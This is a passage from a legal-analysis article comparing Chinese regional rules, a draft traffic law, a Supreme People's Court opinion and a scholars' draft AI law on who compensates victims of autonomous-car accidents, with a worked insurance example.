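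The Beijing report avoids this problem by keeping the existing order of payment. China National Radio (2026) explains the judges' reasoning in *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔？* ("Who pays when a smart car crashes?") through the case of the L3 car with the new software. A man surnamed Liu lends the car to a man surnamed Zhou, and it seriously injures a pedestrian while its automated driving system is activated. The carmaker's log shows a takeover request, but Zhou says it came too late to act on.

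The judges hold Zhou partly liable for not taking over in time and the carmaker partly liable for a defective system. Liu did nothing wrong by lending the car and owes nothing. The pedestrian does not have to wait for anyone to work out these shares, because the insurers pay in the usual order even if the car may have been defective. An insurer cannot use the carmaker's acceptance of responsibility for a traffic violation as a reason to refuse payment. An insurer, owner or driver who has paid can recover the money from the carmaker. British law has a similar arrangement for cars approved to drive themselves.

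This moves the problem of proof from the victim to the insurer, which is better able to handle it but may still fail. Zhang Lang, chief actuary of the insurer PICC Property and Casualty, told the forum that insurers may struggle to get accident data and prove technical defects when they seek recourse. Zheng's presumption of causation would therefore help insurers as well as victims, if courts applied it to recourse claims.

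In November 2026 the Insurance Association approved model clauses for commercial insurance on connected electric cars in trial areas, as Beijing Business Today (2026) reports in *智能网联新能源车险示范条款"过审"* ("Model insurance clauses for connected electric cars approved"). Insurers still have to file prices and adapt their systems before selling the policies. Long Ge, co-founder of Zhongtuobang, expects that carmakers will have to share some data and accept claims from insurers that have already paid victims. At present, Long says, insurers that cannot recover the money pass the cost on to all car owners.

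### An invented example

Suppose an L3 car with its automated driving system activated kills a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. The family's loss is 1,000,000 yuan, all of it in the death and disability category of compulsory insurance. The owner is in the driver's seat and has 2,000,000 yuan of commercial liability cover from the insurer that sold the compulsory policy.

The regulator's 2020 limits for compulsory insurance are 180,000 yuan for death and disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property damage. If the insured vehicle bears no responsibility for the accident, the limit for death and disability falls to 18,000. The table uses these figures and excludes legal costs.

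| Outcome | Compulsory insurance pays | Commercial insurance pays | Family receives | Insurer recovers from carmaker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defect proved, driver not at fault | 180,000 | 820,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Defect proved, driver 30% responsible | 180,000 | 820,000 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| No defect proved, vehicle side responsible | 180,000 | 820,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| No defect proved, vehicle side not at fault | 18,000 | 98,200 | 116,200 | 0 |

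The first three rows follow the Beijing judges' order of payment, on the assumption that the insurer can recover both payments from the carmaker. The family receives the same amount in each, and only the insurer's recovery changes. The owner pays nothing because the commercial policy is large enough. With only 500,000 yuan of commercial cover, the owner would have to pay the remaining 320,000 and could get it back only by suing the carmaker and proving a defect.

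The last row shows what could happen if a court treated the vehicle side as blameless because the driver was blameless. The compulsory insurer would pay the lower limit of 18,000 yuan, leaving a loss of 982,000 yuan. Under the 10% cap in Article 76, the vehicle side would owe at most 98,200 yuan, and the family would go without at least 883,800 yuan. The Beijing model case avoids this result because the police hold the vehicle side mainly responsible even though the system was driving. A court could also avoid it by relying on the part of Article 76 that gives a blameless pedestrian full compensation.

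A compensation fund could pay the missing 883,800 yuan without anyone having to prove a defect. The 2019 article on tort liability proposes an industry fund for public transport, which would not cover this privately owned car, but carmakers could pay into a similar fund for private ones. Equal contributions would make careful manufacturers subsidise careless ones, so the amounts would have to depend on each company's accident record. Zheng's proposal of liability without fault for high-risk AI could produce the same payment without a fund, if the car counted as high-risk and the liable provider or user had the money or insurance to pay.

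## How Chinese regulations and courts compare with Zheng's proposals

China has no general AI law, so no court can yet apply Zheng's risk categories to a car. Victims rely on the Civil Code, the current traffic law and, in some cities, local regulations. A revision of the traffic law is still in draft. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes in September 2026.

Zheng Zhifeng's 2024 articles predate the draft law and the guidance, and similarities between the rules and Zheng's proposals do not prove influence. According to Sixth Tone, the government's adviser on the self-driving part of the draft law was Zheng Fei, but Zheng Zhifeng helped write the scholars' draft AI law.

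| Rules | Who pays the victim first, after insurance | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen regulations (2022) | The driver at L3 and L4; the owner or manager of an L5 car with no driver | The producer or seller, if the car was defective |
| Shanghai measures (2022) | The company running the vehicle | The manufacturer or another responsible party |
| Scholars' draft AI law (2024) | A provider that breached its duties, or a user at fault | The producer or seller, if the product was defective |
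| Draft traffic law (2026) | The "motor vehicle side", as now | The producer or seller, if the car was defective |
| Supreme People's Court opinion (2026) | Whoever is liable under existing law; at L2, the victim can sue driver and maker together | The driver, the maker or both, depending on fault and defect |

### Shenzhen

Shenzhen's rule that the driver pays first applies to L4 cars as well as L3, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen Clarifies Responsibility for Autonomous Driving-related Traffic Accidents* (2022). China Policy lists owners and users as well as drivers among those who can sue over a defect. The owner or manager pays first only when an L5 car is travelling without a driver, which is allowed only in areas chosen by the traffic police.

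Article 35 of the Shenzhen People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022) requires drivers of L3 and L4 cars to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time. An L4 car in Shenzhen must therefore have a driver, although the national standard does not require anyone to supervise an L4 car within its design conditions. An L3 driver who reads a message is breaking the Shenzhen rule. The rule makes it easier to justify charging that driver, but it also removes most of the benefit of an L3 car.

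The regulations are inconsistent when judged by Zheng's distinction between AI that assists a human and AI that replaces one. They define all these cars as ones that a system can operate "instead of a man", yet they give the driver nearly the same duties as at L2.

Shenzhen's order of payment is closer to Zheng's. In both, the victim claims against a user of the technology, and the companies behind it become involved later. But Zheng would also let victims claim against a provider, regardless of fault if the AI is high-risk. To sue the carmaker directly, a victim in Shenzhen has to prove a defect under ordinary product liability law.

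Several other provisions make recourse easier:

- Cars must record their driving mode, position and video for at least 90 seconds before an accident.
- An external light must show when the system is driving, so a bystander may be able to say whether it was activated.
- Manufacturers must register updates to the driving system with the city, which gives a court a date for each version. This would help with Zheng's point that the defences available to producers have to take account of updates.

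However, cars only have to keep the accident data for 30 days. A driver who pays the victim after a year of litigation may find that the evidence against the manufacturer is gone, so anyone who might seek recourse should ask for the data immediately.

Shenzhen also requires manufacturers to investigate at once when they learn of a possible dangerous defect, and to recall the product if they confirm the defect. The duty Zheng proposes, to keep monitoring products after sale, goes further because it applies before the manufacturer learns of a possible defect.

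Drivers will seldom have to pay large sums themselves, since the city registers these cars only if they have third-party liability insurance on top of the compulsory policy. The accident rules cover only registered cars, and separate rules apply to vehicles on road tests or in demonstration projects.

### Shanghai and Beijing

In Shanghai, the company running the vehicle "shall first bear the corresponding compensation liability" (translation from CleanTechnica's *China's Most Updated Autonomous Driving Framework*) and can seek recourse afterwards.

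This is the local rule closest to Zheng's 2024 proposals. A robotaxi company provides an AI service to its passengers and uses an AI product it may have bought from someone else, so it could be either a "provider" or a "user" in Zheng's terms. Either way, a victim could claim against it without identifying the software developer. The two rules probably differ in accidents where nobody was at fault. "Corresponding" liability presumably means whatever the vehicle side owes under the ordinary accident rules, which could be as little as 10% of the loss. Under Zheng's rule for high-risk AI, the company would owe full compensation.

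Shanghai's 2021 measures on testing and using intelligent connected vehicles, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法*, apply to road tests, demonstration projects and commercial services at L3 and L4, although CleanTechnica describes the Chinese framework as also covering privately owned L4 and L5 cars. The measures are therefore a poor basis for deciding who pays when a privately owned car hits someone. In November 2022 the Shanghai People's Congress adopted separate rules for driverless vehicles in one district, the *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022), again to promote new uses of the technology.

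Beijing's regulation, adopted in 2024 and in effect since April 1, 2025, makes manufacturers mainly responsible for the quality of the vehicle and operators mainly responsible for running it safely. CleanTechnica infers that an investigation would start with these companies. That is plausible, but a duty to run a vehicle safely does not by itself require the operator to pay a victim first. Zheng would also hold each company responsible for its own role, but specifies whom the victim should claim against first.

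In *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, Yu, Zhu and Zheng studied the city's 2024 draft regulations. This Zheng is Zheng Lin of Dalian Maritime University, not Zheng Zhifeng. They consider accident liability, insurance and road access among the hardest questions for the city. They still favour local laws before a national one, because cities can try out rules and learn from the results. Baidu and Huawei, which both develop driving systems, helped fund the research.

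Kong Xiangwen, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Caijing that local lawmakers lack the authority to settle matters such as liability. In the 2025 comparative study of local regulations, Yang Lixin finds that some have specific rules on accident liability, but most have only general ones.

Yang Lixin's division between liability of the person and liability of the car differs from Shenzhen's. Under Yang's approach, activating the driving system would move the claim to product liability, and so to the manufacturer. In Shenzhen, an L3 driver pays first whether or not the system was activated. Zheng's distinction between assisting and replacing a human concerns what caused the harm rather than which body of law governs the claim.

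### The national drafts of 2021 and 2026

Under the Ministry of Public Security's 2021 draft, the authorities would determine the responsibility of the driver and the system developer "according to law" for both traffic violations and accidents. The draft did not specify who should pay first or how to divide the loss, and the legislature left the self-driving provisions out of the text it passed that year.

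The 2026 draft had its first reading on August 25, and its wording could change at later readings. The legislature took public comments until September 26, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Under Article 97 of the new draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for a traffic violation committed while the automated driving function was activated. A company that believes the function had nothing to do with the violation must prove it. Zheng Fei told Caijing that the drafters based the test on activation rather than the car's automation level for practical reasons. Kong would like later rules to cover technology suppliers and operators too, since the draft concentrates responsibility on carmakers and importers.

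Article 97 covers traffic violations but not compensation. Suppose an L3 car with its system activated runs a red light and injures a blameless cyclist, leaving 300,000 yuan of losses after compulsory insurance. The carmaker is responsible for the violation. A human driver would normally get a warning or a fine of 50 to 200 yuan, and the draft leaves the procedure for carmakers to later regulations. Compensation for the 300,000 yuan falls under Article 91, which keeps the rules of the current Article 76.

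The cyclist could argue that the vehicle side was at fault because the car ran a red light, and so must pay in full. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the "vehicle side" is the driver, the owner or the carmaker. The draft also keeps the conflict between full compensation for a blameless cyclist and the 10% cap on a blameless vehicle side's liability.

Article 93 confirms that producers and sellers must compensate for accidents caused by defective vehicles "according to law", which means under the existing product liability rules. Newly Possible's *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial English guide, likewise places the draft's self-driving provisions on investigation and insurance within the framework of the general accident articles. The draft also provides for a road accident relief fund, but this advances only funeral and emergency treatment costs,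 so it would not replace a fund that pays for accidents where no defect can be proved.

Zhang Li thinks it is too early for the traffic law to regulate civil liability. Zhang told Yicai that doing so would mean adding manufacturers, operators and system developers to the parties who can be liable. Waiting avoids writing a bad rule into national law, but people injured in the meantime have to claim under rules written for human drivers.

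The burden of proof in Article 97 resembles Zheng's presumption of causation, because both require the company that holds the data to show that its system was not the cause. But Article 97 determines whom the police hold responsible, while Zheng's presumption would help a victim claim compensation. A carmaker that fails to prove its case under Article 97 has not admitted that the car was defective, but the car's running a clearly visible red light in good weather would be strong evidence of a defect.

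Another provision, Article 96, affects Zheng's fog example. It requires manufacturers to make sure that the function cannot be activated outside its design conditions. If those conditions exclude heavy fog, the function should not turn on. If it does, the user could argue that the manufacturer failed in its duty. The user might still be at fault for ignoring an obvious danger, but would no longer clearly bear the whole loss.

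The draft regulates users less than manufacturers. It bans anyone from altering an automated driving function without authorisation and requires manufacturers to train owners and describe the design conditions honestly. Zhang would add duties for people who use cars with hacked or deceived systems. Breaking such a duty would be good evidence of fault in a claim against the user.

### The Supreme People's Court

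The Supreme People's Court published its opinion on AI disputes on September 7, 2026, while the legislature was still collecting comments on the draft. The opinion has 24 articles and guides courts in applying existing law. For accidents involving autonomous vehicles or driver assistance, courts are to apply the Civil Code and the traffic law, and to uphold claims against producers and sellers when a defect caused the accident.

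The opinion is most specific about cars with driver assistance. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that Guiding Case 271 and the four cases published with it dealt with criminal liability. For civil claims, the opinion allows the victim to claim against the driver and the producer or seller together if a defect and the driver's fault combine to cause the same harm.

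It does not set each party's share of liability. Under the Civil Code's general rule for separate acts that together cause one harm, each party pays according to its responsibility, or equally if the shares cannot be determined. Suppose an L2 car hits a stationary car it failed to detect while the L2 car's driver was looking at a phone, and the other motorist has 200,000 yuan of uninsured losses. If the court held the driver 70% responsible and the manufacturer 30%, the driver would owe 140,000 yuan and the manufacturer 60,000 yuan.

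The opinion has no matching passage on joint claims for L3, although a driver's late takeover could combine with a defect in the same way. The Beijing judges' model case holds both the driver and the carmaker partly liable, which suggests that courts can reach this result anyway. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, said the opinion deliberately leaves open the questions on which there is no agreement yet.

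The court and Zheng disagree about the basis of liability for AI in general. Article 3 of the opinion bases liability on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules") that even high-risk uses in medicine and finance only raise the level of care that a service provider must take. Zheng would impose liability for high-risk AI regardless of fault. The court could hardly have adopted this rule, since judges cannot create a category of strict liability that the legislature has not enacted.

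The disagreement matters less for cars. Sun explains that autonomous vehicles come under product liability because they are physical products that can injure people directly. The manufacturer therefore pays even if it was careful, as Zheng would want for high-risk AI, but only if the car was defective. To decide whether it was, courts should consider the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn, and how much control the user has over it. Zheng also gives weight to learning and the human's role, but uses the human's role mainly to decide causation.

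The court's approach to evidence is more cautious than Zheng's. Like the Beijing judges, the court relies on orders to hand over driving records and on findings against a party that refuses without good reason. These measures do not help when the manufacturer cooperates but the records are inconclusive. The claim against the manufacturer could then fail, though it might succeed under Zheng's presumption of causation.

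The opinion also supports consumers' claims against companies that exaggerate a car's level of automation. But a pedestrian hit by the car is not the company's customer and would normally have to argue that the misleading description made the product defective.

### The scholars' draft AI law

Zheng supported the 2024 draft by Zhang and colleagues as part of a group. Its basic rule is that a provider pays if its AI harms someone and the provider failed to meet its obligations under the law. For "critical" AI, a category with stricter supervision, the provider pays unless it proves it was not at fault. A user pays if at fault.

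The draft's rule is milder than Zheng's own proposal from the same year. If an autonomous vehicle counted as critical AI, its provider could escape liability by proving that it had taken proper care. In Weaver's deer example, where both cars worked as intended, a robotaxi company could probably prove this, and the injured passenger would get nothing from the company. Under Zheng's rule for high-risk AI, the company would have to pay. Seven people wrote the draft, so the difference may reflect a compromise.

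Under the draft, as under the Shenzhen and Shanghai rules, a provider or user who has compensated the victim can then recover the money from the producer and seller if the product was defective. The victim can also claim directly from the producer or seller. If one company is both provider and producer, as when a carmaker runs its own robotaxis, the victim can choose between a product liability claim, which requires a defect but no fault, and a claim under the AI law. The AI law claim requires no defect, but the company can defend itself by showing that it was not at fault, at least if the AI is critical.

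If a provider or user is insured, the victim can claim first from the insurer and then from the liable party for any shortfall. A company that knows of a serious safety risk and does nothing may also owe punitive damages.

Article 75 covers autonomous vehicles specifically. Developers and providers must make them safe, and in an emergency the cars must not treat some road users unreasonably worse than others. Users must learn how the automated functions work and use them as the traffic rules and the manual require. A user who switches the system on in fog against the manual's instructions would break this duty, which fits Zheng's 2018 view that such a user is liable.

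But the draft might not apply to that user, because Article 95 excludes people who use AI for personal or family purposes. Read literally, that covers most private motorists. Even without this exclusion, other laws override the draft's rule on users if they assign liability differently, as the traffic law does. The draft would therefore change more for robotaxi companies and carmakers than for ordinary drivers.

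Article 95 also excludes free and open-source AI, although Zheng's own article on AI products sees no need for a special open-source defence.
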